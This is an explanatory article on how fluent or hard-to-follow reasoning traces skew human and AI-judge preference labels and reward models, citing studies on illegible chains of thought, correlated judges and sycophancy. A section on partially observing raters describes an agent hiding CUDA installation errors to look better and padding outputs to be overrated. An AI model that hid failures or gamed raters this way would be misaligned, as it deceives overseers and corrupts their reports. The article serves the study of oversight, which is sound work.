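# How hard-to-follow reasoning distorts human and AI preference labels

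## From reasoning trace to preference label

Large language models learn partly from judgments of their output. A person or another model compares two answers, or grades the steps of one, and developers train the model toward whatever was rated higher. Many models now write pages of reasoning before they answer, so the judge often has to assess that reasoning too and may be unable to follow it.

Suppose a disease affects 1% of a population, and a test detects 90% of cases but gives a false alarm for 9% of healthy people. A rater compares two solutions for how likely a person with a positive result is to have the disease. The correct solution is a single line, 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0891) ≈ 9%. The other argues over four polished paragraphs that the chance is 90% because the test detects 90% of cases. A rater who knows Bayes's theorem will recognize 0.0891 as 9% of the 99% who are healthy, but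 one who cannot work out where that number came from sees a bare fraction next to four paragraphs of explanation. That rater may well pick the explanation, and the dataset will store the choice in the same form as a choice of the correct solution.

### Traces, raters and labels

A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that a model writes before or alongside its answer. Researchers also call it a chain of thought, or a rationale when someone shows it to justify the answer. Ke, Jiao and colleagues (2025) recount in *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* that users first obtained traces by adding a phrase such as "Let us think step by step" to the question. Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to write long ones. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) split the traces of small Qwen3 models into steps at blank lines. They counted dozens to more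 than a hundred steps per trace in ordinary mode, and hundreds to more than a thousand in "thinking" mode.

A rater is the person or model that gives the label. A preference label records which of two outputs the rater found better, or whether a single output is acceptable. In the pairwise form, each dataset entry holds a prompt *x*, a preferred response *y*⁺ and a rejected response *y*⁻. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating such entries as ground truth, since raters work under instructions, time pressure and ambiguity, and may reward confidence in a wrong answer. A step label marks one step of a trace as correct (+1), neutral (0) or incorrect (−1). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that this label applies to the step itself and need not indicate whether the solution is on the right path.

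A model judge is a language model that rates responses in place of a human. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used one for its R1 system. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, judged each pair of responses four times, with their order assigned at random. The company averaged the four judgments, kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 1, and balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected responses, which left 66,000 pairs. These precautions address order and length, but they would not catch a judge that misunderstood the same answer all four times. DeepSeek limited that risk by using only non-reasoning questions for these pairs.

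### From labels to a reward

A reward model turns labels into a score that training can push upward. Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. In words, every response has a hidden score, and the chance that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores. In symbols:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))}}$$

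Here *r* is the score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between scores matter. Training adjusts *r* to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing −log σ(gap) over all pairs.

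If 70% of raters prefer the fluent wrong solution to the disease problem, the formula's best-fitting scores put it ahead by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Hiring more raters of the same kind only makes this estimate more precise. A misreading that most raters share reverses the gap between the solutions, whereas random carelessness only shrinks it. For example, raters who guess half the time and otherwise choose correctly will pick the right solution 75% of the time, which still puts it ahead by about 1.1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), another textbook, makes the general point that the score represents whatever aspects of the response the rater was using.

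A process reward model (PRM) learns from step labels to score each step of a trace, whereas an ordinary reward model gives one score to the whole response. At the end of each step, a PRM typically estimates the probability that the step is correct, given the problem and everything before it. The usual alternative for reasoning tasks is an outcome reward model, which learns only from whether the final answer was right, so its training data counts a correct answer reached through bad reasoning as a success.

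### Legible, correct, faithful, useful

A trace is legible to a rater who can follow it from step to step. It is correct if its steps hold, faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the model's answer, and useful to the model if writing it improves the answer. These properties are easy to confuse in discussions of "good reasoning", but none of them guarantees another. For example, the four polished paragraphs about the disease test are perfectly legible but wrong.

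Whether a trace matters to the model is hard to see from outside. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this by cutting traces off at successive points, forcing an answer, and comparing its probability with the probability after the full trace. Where the cuts made almost no difference, the model had in effect settled on its answer before the reasoning began, however checkable the text. Du and colleagues worked at the level of single steps. In one geometry trace they found two self-checks that read almost alike. One left the probability of the model's eventual answer unchanged, and the other raised it from about 52% to about 94%. When they had model judges pick out such consequential steps from the text, the best judge without special training scored nine times below the ceiling that measurement noise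 allowed. (Whether a trace helps some *other* model that reads it is a separate matter, transfer utility, which Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, take up.)

A rater sees only the text of a reasoning trace. If they can follow it, they can judge its correctness, but they can't determine its faithfulness or usefulness directly from the text.

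Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, split the reader's side of the problem in two. *Legibility*, in their definition, is whether a human with the same language abilities as the person who asked the question can understand the reasoning. *Coverage* is whether the trace contains all the steps that a human with the asker's expertise would need to reach the same output, without adding any non-trivial step. Each gets a score from 0 to 4. Their examples, all for the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs 3 and 4, pull the two apart:

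| Trace | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Full derivation that names the Pythagorean theorem | 4 | 4 |
| All the arithmetic, theorem not named | 4 | 3 |
| Only "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" | 4 | 2 |
| Full derivation in German, for a question in English | 0 | 4 |
| Full derivation, then a switch to an invented "Newton's law of triangles" that gives 2.92 | 4 | 4 |

The last row gets full marks on both scores because neither measures correctness. The final answer was 5, and a reader could see the reasoning needed to reach it.

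Emmons and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge traces from five 2025 reasoning models on hard benchmarks. The models scored between 97.3% and 99.9% of the maximum for legibility, and between 95.3% and 99.4% for coverage. These scores are limited evidence that human raters can follow the traces. The researchers scored only traces that ended in a correct answer, which leaves out the wrong ones that a rater might accept. They also acknowledge that the judge's own ability implicitly determines which steps a trace may skip. A human with ten minutes per problem may be unable to fill gaps that Gemini can, so a near-perfect score from Gemini doesn't guarantee that the human could follow the trace.

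### Training that rewards only the answer

Developers train many reasoning models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a program checks each final answer, and training then makes the text of successful attempts more likely. For R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, DeepSeek rewarded only correct answers and a format in which tags separate the reasoning from the answer. If two attempts reach the right answer in the right format, they receive the same reward, even if one is in clear English and the other is a jumble of English and Chinese. The training therefore doesn't favor the clear one.

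R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training, but its traces were hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the target language. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this made traces more readable but performance slightly worse.

Traces stay close to ordinary language mostly because of the model's earlier training on human text. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) describe some indirect pressures on traces in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The same weights may produce both the trace and the final response, so training the response to look good can also change the trace. And if developers show traces to human raters, the traces may sway the preferences that a reward model later learns. Raters' difficulty reading traces can therefore affect training even when no one set out to grade the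 reasoning.

Removing the pressure does not always make traces worse. Yu and colleagues trained a small Qwen2.5 model on 40 tasks, rewarding only the final answer. They checked whether a second model, given a trace with the answer removed, reached the same answer with and without the question. This measure fell on 17 of the 40 tasks, and the model's own dependence on its trace fell on 19. On a matrix-manipulation task, accuracy improved while the traces became high-level plans with no intermediate results. But both measures reliably rose on tasks where accuracy gained more than 50 points, presumably because the model needed the reasoning there. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* (2026) reports that training on mathematics, especially at high temperature (more random sampling), produced high accuracy but also nonsensical tokens in the traces.

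### How strange traces get

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) gave 14 models questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science problems. Ten were reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero, QwQ, Qwen3 235B and six Claude models. GPT-4o graded the reasoning traces for illegibility in chunks of about 5,000 characters. A grade of 1 meant clear text, and anything above 5 was hard to monitor. One R1 passage on a chemistry problem, graded 8, contained the words "Mom likes y'all base abstracts." Every reasoning model outside the Claude family sometimes wrote illegible text but always returned to legible text for the answer. Illegibility increased toward the end of a trace and on harder questions.

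To test whether QwQ needed its illegible text, Jose cut its traces at the first chunk that scored 6 or more for illegibility and demanded an immediate answer. Incorrect answers rose by 36%. Yet across 100 samples per question, the correlation between legibility and correctness averaged only *r* = 0.061. Jose concluded that QwQ makes some use of the illegible text, but that the text works no better than plain language. A commenter objected that the cut also removes any sensible reasoning that comes later. Jose got similar results with 500-character chunks, but this does not fully answer the objection, because the cut still removes everything after it.

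The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist, in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, ran the same code with a different hosting company and could not reproduce Jose's figures for R1. Mean illegibility fell from 4.30 to about 2.3. No trace scored above 5, where Jose had reported 29.4% above 7, and the share of incorrect answers dropped from 40.3% to 28.8%. The gibberish most likely came from a badly configured server, and Jose accepted the criticism. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) also found R1 readable, but it did reproduce the QwQ traces. It found that judges disagreed about the same traces, and that GPT-4o tended to give worse scores to Chinese passages that made sense in context and to traces in which the model backtracked. So some models do produce meaningless text, but the scores don't separate it from text that is merely hard to follow.

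### Four reasons a rater fails to follow

The mixture matters because a rater can fail to follow a trace for different reasons. The text may be odd or meaningless, as in QwQ's worst passages. It may skip steps the rater needs. When the reasoning is correct but skips such steps, it is compressed reasoning, and the single line about the disease test is a small example. The trace may also be too long, since few people will check a thousand steps with equal care. Or the rater may lack the subject knowledge. In nostalgebraist's rerun, GPT-4o marked one trace down partly for notation that might confuse readers unfamiliar with SMILES, a way of writing molecules as strings of characters. The notation probably wouldn't have confused a chemist.

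A rater usually notices gibberish and can decline to judge it. Raters are less likely to notice that they can't follow reasoning that skips steps, is very long or requires knowledge they lack, because every sentence may still read well. They can then form an opinion and record a label without having checked anything. Experiments on preference labels mostly study these less obvious cases.

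## How surface features take over when a rater cannot check the reasoning

When a rater can't check a reasoning trace, the label can still depend on how often such traces turn out to be right, how cautious the rater means to be, and how well the text reads. A simple model illustrates how these factors take over as the ability to check declines. Its numbers are round ones chosen for convenience, not estimates from real raters.

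### One rater, one trace

The rater accepts a trace when

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} + d\,x + w\,s > t$$

Here *p* is the share of traces the rater expects to be valid before reading any. The signal *x* is the impression the rater gets from trying to check the steps. It averages +*d*/2 for valid reasoning and −*d*/2 for invalid reasoning, with noise of standard deviation 1, so *d* measures how different the two look to this rater. The signal is multiplied by *d* because that is the weight Bayes's theorem gives it when the noise is normally distributed. Surface quality *s* runs from −1 for terse text to +1 for fluent text, *w* is the weight the rater gives it, and *t* is the threshold for acceptance.

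At *d* = 3, the term *d·x* averages +4.5 for valid reasoning and −4.5 for invalid reasoning, so it usually outweighs everything else. At *d* = 0.5, the averages are only +0.125 and −0.125. As *d* approaches 0, the term shrinks to zero, and the label depends only on the prior, the threshold and *s*.

Suppose raters expect half of all traces to be valid, so the first term is 0, and let *w* = 0.5. A lenient rater has *t* = −0.5 and a strict one has *t* = +0.5.

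| Label | *d* = 3 | *d* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater accepts a correct fluent trace | 97% | 99% |
| Lenient rater accepts a wrong fluent trace | 12% | 96% |
| Strict rater rejects a wrong terse trace | 97% | 99% |
| Strict rater rejects a correct terse trace | 12% | 96% |

At *d* = 0.5, the lenient rater accepts nearly everything fluent, and the strict rater rejects nearly everything terse. Raters who cannot follow the reasoning can therefore produce false acceptances in one dataset and false rejections in another. A grading rule that counts every unproven step as wrong makes a rater strict in this sense.

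The model is a version of signal detection theory, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) summarizes with two quantities. Sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the evidence for signal and for noise, in units of their spread. The criterion, *c*, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between them. In the rater model, *d* is the sensitivity, while *t*, *w·s* and the prior only move the criterion.

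In real judgments, the criterion and *d′* are only approximately separate. When *Represented but misread* (2026) added a sentence stating a base rate to language models' prompts, the criterion moved by 0.42 on average and *d′* by 0.13. Adding reasoning can also affect mainly the criterion. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a shift toward acceptance, while *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a shift toward rejection.

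### Two traces side by side

Now let the rater compare a correct terse trace (*s* = −1) with a wrong fluent one (*s* = +1), as in the disease-test example. The prior and threshold apply equally to both traces, so they cancel. With *w* = 0.5 and both signals at their averages, the correct trace scores *d*²/2 − 0.5 and the wrong one −*d*²/2 + 0.5. The log-odds of choosing the correct trace are the difference:

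$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{wrong})} = d^2 - 1$$

The rater picks the correct trace more than 99.9% of the time at *d* = 3, 50% of the time at *d* = 1, and about 32% of the time at *d* = 0.5. If the two traces were equally fluent, the rater with *d* = 0.5 would pick the correct one 56% of the time, so the difference in fluency pushes them below chance.

Holding the signals at their averages is a simplification. If they vary and the rater always picks the higher-scoring trace, the correct trace wins about 97% of the time at *d* = 3 and 14% at *d* = 0.5. The break-even point stays at *d* = 1.

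### Why more raters do not help

If five independent raters each have a 32% chance of choosing the correct trace, their majority vote is correct only about 19% of the time. With 25 such raters, this falls to about 3%. Majority voting is usually justified by the Condorcet jury theorem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) states that if every voter is better than chance and votes independently, a larger panel is more accurate and approaches certainty. By the same arithmetic, if every voter is worse than chance, the majority becomes almost certain to be wrong as the panel grows.

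Model judges often fail the independence condition too. Kohli had nine models from seven families label 1,000 items on whether one sentence follows from another, and compared them with the majority of 100 human annotators. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ, the effective number of independent votes is

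$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

which came to about 2.2 for Kohli's panel. Accuracy is no guarantee of independence. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three leading judges from different companies that were each 91–93% accurate. They all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Asking one model repeatedly adds even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for panels made of a single Qwen3 model, which would make ten votes worth little more than one.

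Correlation between raters is a separate problem from bias. When the five raters judge independently and each chooses the right trace 32% of the time, their majority is right only 19% of the time, because each rater is more likely than not to choose the wrong trace. The majority would do better, at 32%, if the raters always agreed with one another.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, put the distinction into a formula. Their subject is a hypothesis, that distressing work shifts what raters prefer, but the formula applies to any shared shift. If a response normally wins with probability *p*₀, and a fraction *f* of labels come from raters whose probability differs by δ, the dataset shows

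$$\bar p = p_0 + f\delta$$

Correlation among raters makes this average harder to estimate but doesn't change it. If half the labels in the terse-against-fluent comparison come from raters with *d* = 3 and half from raters with *d* = 0.5, the correct trace still wins 66% of the time, but its lead in log-odds drops from 8 to about 0.7. Once the weaker raters supply more than about 74% of the labels, the wrong trace wins more often.

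Randomly swapping labels, like the random carelessness described earlier, weakens a preference but doesn't reverse it unless more than half the labels are swapped. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), a small reward model's average gap between chosen and rejected responses halved when about 16% of the labels were randomly swapped. For a larger model, it took about 33%. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with half its labels random still scored 0.757 on RewardBench, a test of preference judgments. With all labels random, it scored 0.532, close to chance.

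*Aligning to Illusions* swapped 50% of labels, which leaves no information in them. The correlation between the reward model's scores and response length rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with the swapped labels. So a reward model can rely on a surface feature even when the raters had no consistent preference for it.

### How the reward model acquires a weight on style

More often, the weight presumably comes from the labels. In the pairwise example, the rater's score for a trace is ±*d*²/2 for validity plus *w·s* for surface quality, and the choice follows the Bradley–Terry formula. A reward model fitted to many such choices reproduces them best by learning the same two weights. From raters with *d* = 3, it learns 4.5 for validity and 0.5 for surface quality. From raters with *d* = 0.5, it learns 0.125 and 0.5, so surface quality counts four times as much as validity. This assumes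 that the reward model can distinguish valid reasoning from invalid. If it can't, surface quality may be the only thing it learns.

Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers, estimates such weights explicitly. Its Bradley–Terry fit includes differences in length, headers and lists, so a model gets less credit for style. Instructions to the rater may not remove an unwanted weight. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's Gemma labeled pairs under a written constitution that discouraged sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The reward model fitted to those labels still gave sycophancy a positive coefficient.

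Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when a reward model trained on raters' preferences favors answers that agree with a user's false belief over answers that correct it. For each pair of such answers, they took the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one, then averaged over pairs. When a Bradley–Terry model can match the raters' preferences exactly, the fitted reward favors agreement on average if and only if this average is positive. The proof would also work with "fluent" in place of "agreeing".

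The reward depends on the average log-odds across pairs, so the style that raters prefer in most pairs doesn't always get the higher reward. Suppose raters prefer the fluent answer 60% of the time in each of nine pairs, but only 1% of the time in a tenth, where its error is obvious. The average log-odds are then slightly negative, and terse answers get the higher reward. A few comparisons that raters can check may therefore offset many mild preferences for style.

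Optimizing against a reward model can amplify its preference for agreeing or correcting answers. Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. Sampling more answers and keeping the highest-scoring one made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

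### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give the problem a more general treatment. An AI agent passes through a sequence of states, but the human rater sees only some observations of them. The human forms a belief about what happened and prefers whichever sequence has the higher expected value under that belief. A standard reward model assumes that the human saw everything, so it learns how good the behavior *looks*. Write *J* for a policy's true average value and *J*_obs for its average apparent value. (A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions.)

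Lang and colleagues split the human's mistakes into an average overestimation error, *E*⁺, and an average underestimation error, *E*⁻. By definition,

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^+ - E^-$$

Suppose training finds a policy that looks better than the truly best policy but is actually worse. Then *J*_obs has risen while *J* has fallen, so either *E*⁺ rose or *E*⁻ fell. These are the two failure types:

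- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy increases overestimation and looks better as a result. The definition doesn't require any intent to deceive.
- **Overjustification:** the policy reduces underestimation, but at the cost of true value.

At least one of them must occur if the observations depend deterministically on the states.

Their example of deceptive inflation is an agent that installs graphics drivers, worth 1 point, and then tries to install the CUDA software package. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can suppress error messages, but hiding a failure subtracts a further *r* points. The human sees a log that shows only the driver installation. Either the agent stopped there, for a total of 1, or CUDA failed and the agent hid it, for a total of −4 − *r*. If the human assigns probability *q* to a hidden failure, they value the log at 1 − *q*(5 + *r*), compared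 with −4 for a visible failure. Hiding the failure therefore earns a higher rating whenever *q* < 5/(5 + *r*). With *r* = 1, the human has to be more than 83% sure of a cover-up to rate the log below a visible failure.

In the example of overjustification, an agent is asked to install NumPy, a Python library, with a tool that prints nothing on success. The agent can turn on a detailed log, which the human would rather not read. Suppose the installation works 90% of the time, success earns 5 points, and showing the log loses 1. The trained agent then produces the log whenever a human who sees no output would think there is less than a 70% chance that NumPy was installed. If the human is more trusting than that, the agent doesn't install NumPy and relies on the human to take the lack of output as a sign of success.

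A rater can see the whole text of a reasoning trace, but a step they can't follow is in effect a step they haven't seen. A fluent sentence that covers a gap in the argument therefore works like hiding an error message from the rater. Padding a sound argument because the rater would undervalue the short version works like adding a detailed log to show that a task succeeded, provided the padding has some downside.

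Giving a training method the human's beliefs helps, but it does not always lead to the best policy. In four simulated cases, standard training never found the best policy, while a method given the human's beliefs found it in three, one of them by luck. In the CUDA example, a successful installation looks the same to the human whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so no amount of feedback can reveal how the human values each case separately.

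### When surface quality is evidence, and when raters can abstain

The rater model so far treats *w* as a bias, but fluency can be evidence that a trace is valid. If 62% of valid traces are fluent and 38% of invalid ones are, the correct *w* under Bayes's theorem is about 0.5. A rater who uses it will lose accuracy on correct terse traces and gain accuracy on correct fluent ones, which are more common. Lang and colleagues note that a perfect Bayesian who knew the agent's exact policy would make no error on average, even without seeing anything, though they call this case unrealistic. Training also changes the policy. If it makes wrong traces as fluent as right ones, the correct *w* falls to zero, but the raters' habits and the reward model's fitted weight may not change.

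The rater in the model must also make a choice, whereas real raters can sometimes abstain. A rater who labels a pair only when at least 90% sure needs log-odds beyond ±2.2. In the worked example, that rater would label the pair at *d* = 3 and skip it at *d* = 0.5. Trust-or-Escalate, a framework that Kohli discusses, similarly uses an AI judge's confidence to decide when to pass a case to a human.

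A confidence cutoff can filter out bad labels only if raters know when they can't follow the reasoning. Chen and colleagues asked model judges to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Gemma 3 27B averaged 91 when it correctly accepted work and 76 when it wrongly rejected work, so a cutoff could catch some of its errors. For Qwen3-Next 80B, the judge most prone to wrong rejections, the averages were 94.9 and 94.4.

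## Model judges shown a reasoning trace

Developers who use a model judge must decide whether to show it the reasoning trace along with the answer. The trace gives the judge more to check, but it is also a long, fluent argument for the answer. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) compared judges' verdicts on the same answers with and without the trace.

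### The same answers, judged twice

Four models wrote the answers: Qwen3 in three sizes (8, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and the stronger DeepSeek-V3.1. The researchers sampled 500 questions from each of four datasets: Natural Questions (single-fact questions), HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts), GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH-500 (competition mathematics).

Ten models acted as judges. The prompt told them to reply with one word, "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" if not. A rejection in this experiment may therefore mean only that the judge had doubts.

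Tu and colleagues report false acceptances as "overconfidence" and false rejections as "conservativeness". Both are shares of all answers, so they depend on how many answers were correct. On Natural Questions, Qwen3-8B answered only 23.2% correctly. Dividing overconfidence by 0.768 therefore gives the share of wrong answers that a judge accepted, and dividing conservativeness by 0.232 gives the share of correct answers that it rejected. Qwen3-8B's overconfidence as a judge rose from 38.2% without the trace to 65.8% with it, so the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 50% to 86%.

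| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, answer only | Wrong answers accepted, with trace | Correct answers rejected, answer only | Correct answers rejected, with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 50% | 81% | 16% | 6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75% | 80% | 5% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 92% | 10% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58% | 74% | 6% | 6% |
| GLM-4-32B | 61% | 83% | 3% | 1% |
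| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 19% | 57% | 25% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

The first seven judges, which Tu and colleagues class as weak, all accepted more wrong answers when they saw the trace. In one example, Qwen3-8B was asked who the girl is in Green Day's "21 Guns" video (the reference answer is Lisa Stelly). It put the song on the wrong album, then wrote that it remembered a fan called Amanda Kessel who had a connection with the band. These details are wrong but consistent with one another, so a judge that can't answer the question itself has little reason to reject them.

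The last three judges are the ones classed as strong. Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can sometimes use the trace as evidence, and point to gains in overall accuracy. Claude's accuracy, for instance, rose from 75.8% to 84.0%. But most of these answers were wrong, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored 76.8%. A fairer test is *d′*, the measure of sensitivity described earlier, which here equals

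$$d' = z(\text{share of correct answers accepted}) - z(\text{share of wrong answers accepted})$$

Here *z* converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. For Claude, *d′* is about 1.9 without the trace and 1.6 with it. DeepSeek-V3.1 goes from 1.5 to 1.4, and GPT-4o from 1.7 to 1.5. There were only 116 correct answers, so these small declines could be noise, but none of the three strong judges got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Claude and DeepSeek-V3.1 did clearly change how readily they accepted an answer. That change helped on a dataset where three-quarters of the answers were wrong, but it would hurt on one where most were right.

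### Mathematics and self-judging

GSM8K has the opposite balance of correct and wrong answers, since Qwen3-8B got 94% of the problems right. When the model judged its own answers, seeing the traces raised its accuracy from 75.2% to 94.6%, but accepting every answer would have scored 94.0%. With the traces, it rejected only 0.2% of correct answers, down from 24%, but accepted 26 of the 30 wrong ones, up from 12.

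Tu and colleagues built a subset of MATH-500 with 70 correct and 70 wrong answers to remove this base-rate effect. With the trace, Qwen3-8B's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 53% to 84%, and Qwen3-14B's from 34% to 87%. GPT-4o accepted one wrong answer without the trace and six with it. DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted 83% of wrong answers without the trace and 87% with it, which is worse than some of the "weak" judges. The researchers had classed judges partly by how well they answered factual questions, which evidently didn't predict how well they judged mathematics in snap verdicts.

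The trace also increased the strong judges' caution more on HotpotQA. DeepSeek-V3.1 rejected 38% of correct answers without the trace and 68% with it, while GPT-4o rejected 21% without it and 38% with it.

Tu and colleagues also asked the Qwen3 models to answer a question and then immediately rate their own answer. Qwen3-8B accepted 61.4% of its answers, almost the same as the 61.7% it accepted when it judged those answers and traces separately, so knowing that the reasoning was its own made little difference. In this run, though, seeing the trace raised the share of wrong answers it accepted only from 42% to 49%, far less than in the main experiment, so the size of the effect can vary even for the same judge. Perhaps a model that expects to rate its answer expresses more doubt in the trace.

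### Traces from a stronger model

The strong judges' caution disappeared when DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the traces. Tu and colleagues ran this version with six judges, on Natural Questions and GSM8K only, and every judge passed more answers with the trace on both datasets. On GSM8K this mostly helped, because 95.6% of the answers were right. On Natural Questions, 53.6% were wrong. GPT-4o's results show how much the writer of the trace mattered:

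| Model that wrote the answers and traces | Wrong answers GPT-4o accepted, answer only | Wrong answers GPT-4o accepted, with trace |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 30% | 29% |
| Qwen3-14B | 29% | 37% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 17% | 87% |

When Claude saw DeepSeek's reasoning along with its answers, it accepted 63% of the wrong answers, up from 12%, and rejected 22% of the correct ones, up from 8%. Claude and GPT-4o had both been good at telling correct answers from wrong ones without the reasoning, but this time their sensitivity fell sharply, with *d′* dropping from about 2.6 to 0.4 for Claude and from 2.5 to 0.7 for GPT-4o.

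Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's traces look plausible and well structured even when the answer is wrong. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not rate the traces or vary their quality. DeepSeek-V3.1 was also the only strong generator they tried. If the result holds for other strong generators, it is a problem for developers, who most need reliable labels for the output of their best models.

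### Inserting irrelevant sentences

Natural traces differ in many ways at once, so Tu and colleagues also edited some. They took Qwen3-8B's traces for a different sample of Natural Questions, where 44.8% of the answers were correct, and inserted four true common-sense sentences unrelated to the question. These covered the length of the year, the freezing and boiling points of water, the number of bones in an adult, and the largest ocean and tallest mountain. In other versions, they made one or more of the sentences false, for example by giving the Earth a 100-day year. They placed the sentences at either the start or the end of the trace.

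The table gives each judge's pass rate, the share of all answers it accepted.

| Judge | Answer only | Original trace | True sentences at start | True sentences at end | One false, at start | One false, at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0% | 91.0% | 61.0% | 86.0% | 58.8% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.8% | 87.4% | 58.0% | 81.6% | 55.0% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 85.0% | 74.8% | 88.8% | 73.2% | 87.8% |
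| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.8% | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.4% | 95.0% | 96.4% |
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 48.6% | 18.4% | 39.2% | 13.4% | 35.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.2% | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 1.0% | 1.8% |

True but irrelevant sentences at the start of a reasoning trace lowered every judge's pass rate, though only slightly for Llama. They had less effect at the end, where Qwen3-32B even passed a few more answers. Tu and colleagues compare this to a human reader, who may distrust a whole argument that goes wrong early but forgive a lapse at the end.

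Making one sentence false usually lowered pass rates a little further. Adding more errors had no steady effect: GPT-4o's pass rate with the sentences at the start went from 13.4% with one false sentence to 8.6% with two, 7.8% in the version labeled as having three, and 23.4% in the version labeled "all". (Those last two labels may be swapped, since the printed text for "three" contains more errors than the text for "all". The sequence is uneven in either order.)

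When pass rates fell, the judges were rejecting many correct answers. The insertions didn't change the final answers, so 44.8% were still correct. With true sentences inserted at the start, GPT-4o passed only 18.4% of all answers, so it must have rejected at least 59% of the correct ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 must have rejected at least 97%.

### Fluency or relevance?

Tu and colleagues insert true sentences that are each fluent but make the trace less relevant, although they describe the edit as a test of fluency. When a model starts answering a history question by stating the boiling point of water, a judge has good reason to suspect that the model is malfunctioning or that someone has tampered with the text. A cleaner test of fluency would keep every step and rewrite it in clumsier prose.

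Cai and colleagues come closer to separating the two. They gave 14 judges questions about images, each with a fixed answer, and changed only the explanation. An ordinary explanation supporting the answer reduced the judges' average rejection rate for wrong answers from 42.4% to 29.7%, and a step-by-step rationale reduced it to 28.6%. Explanations built around 41 persuasion techniques, such as flattery and threats, reduced it about as much as ordinary explanations did.

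They also tried two kinds of text that read well but gave the answer no support:

- **Generic filler** about "key visual elements" and "a coherent interpretation" scored as the most fluent text of all on an automatic measure. It made judges very slightly *less* willing to accept an answer.
- **A rationale borrowed from another question** made all 14 judges less willing. Their average rejection of correct answers rose from 23.3% to 54.0%. Human annotators had rated these rationales 4.1 out of 5 for readability but 1.9 for coherence with the answer.

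Well-written text does not persuade a judge unless it argues for the particular answer, but the argument does not have to be sound. The borrowed rationale resembles Tu's inserted sentences and had a similar effect, so Tu's experiment is better evidence that judges penalize irrelevant text than that they reward fluency.

Cai and colleagues also found evidence that explanations can sway judges even when they can check the answer. On a set of easy questions, the judges averaged 93.2% accuracy when they answered for themselves. They rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers without an explanation, but only 77% with a persuasive one. The effect was smaller than on harder questions.

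### Judges that reason before deciding

The main limitation of Tu's study is that the judges had to give a verdict immediately, without writing anything down, so even a capable judge had little chance to recompute a step. This may explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied "uncertain" to about a third of the correct grade-school answers when it saw no trace.

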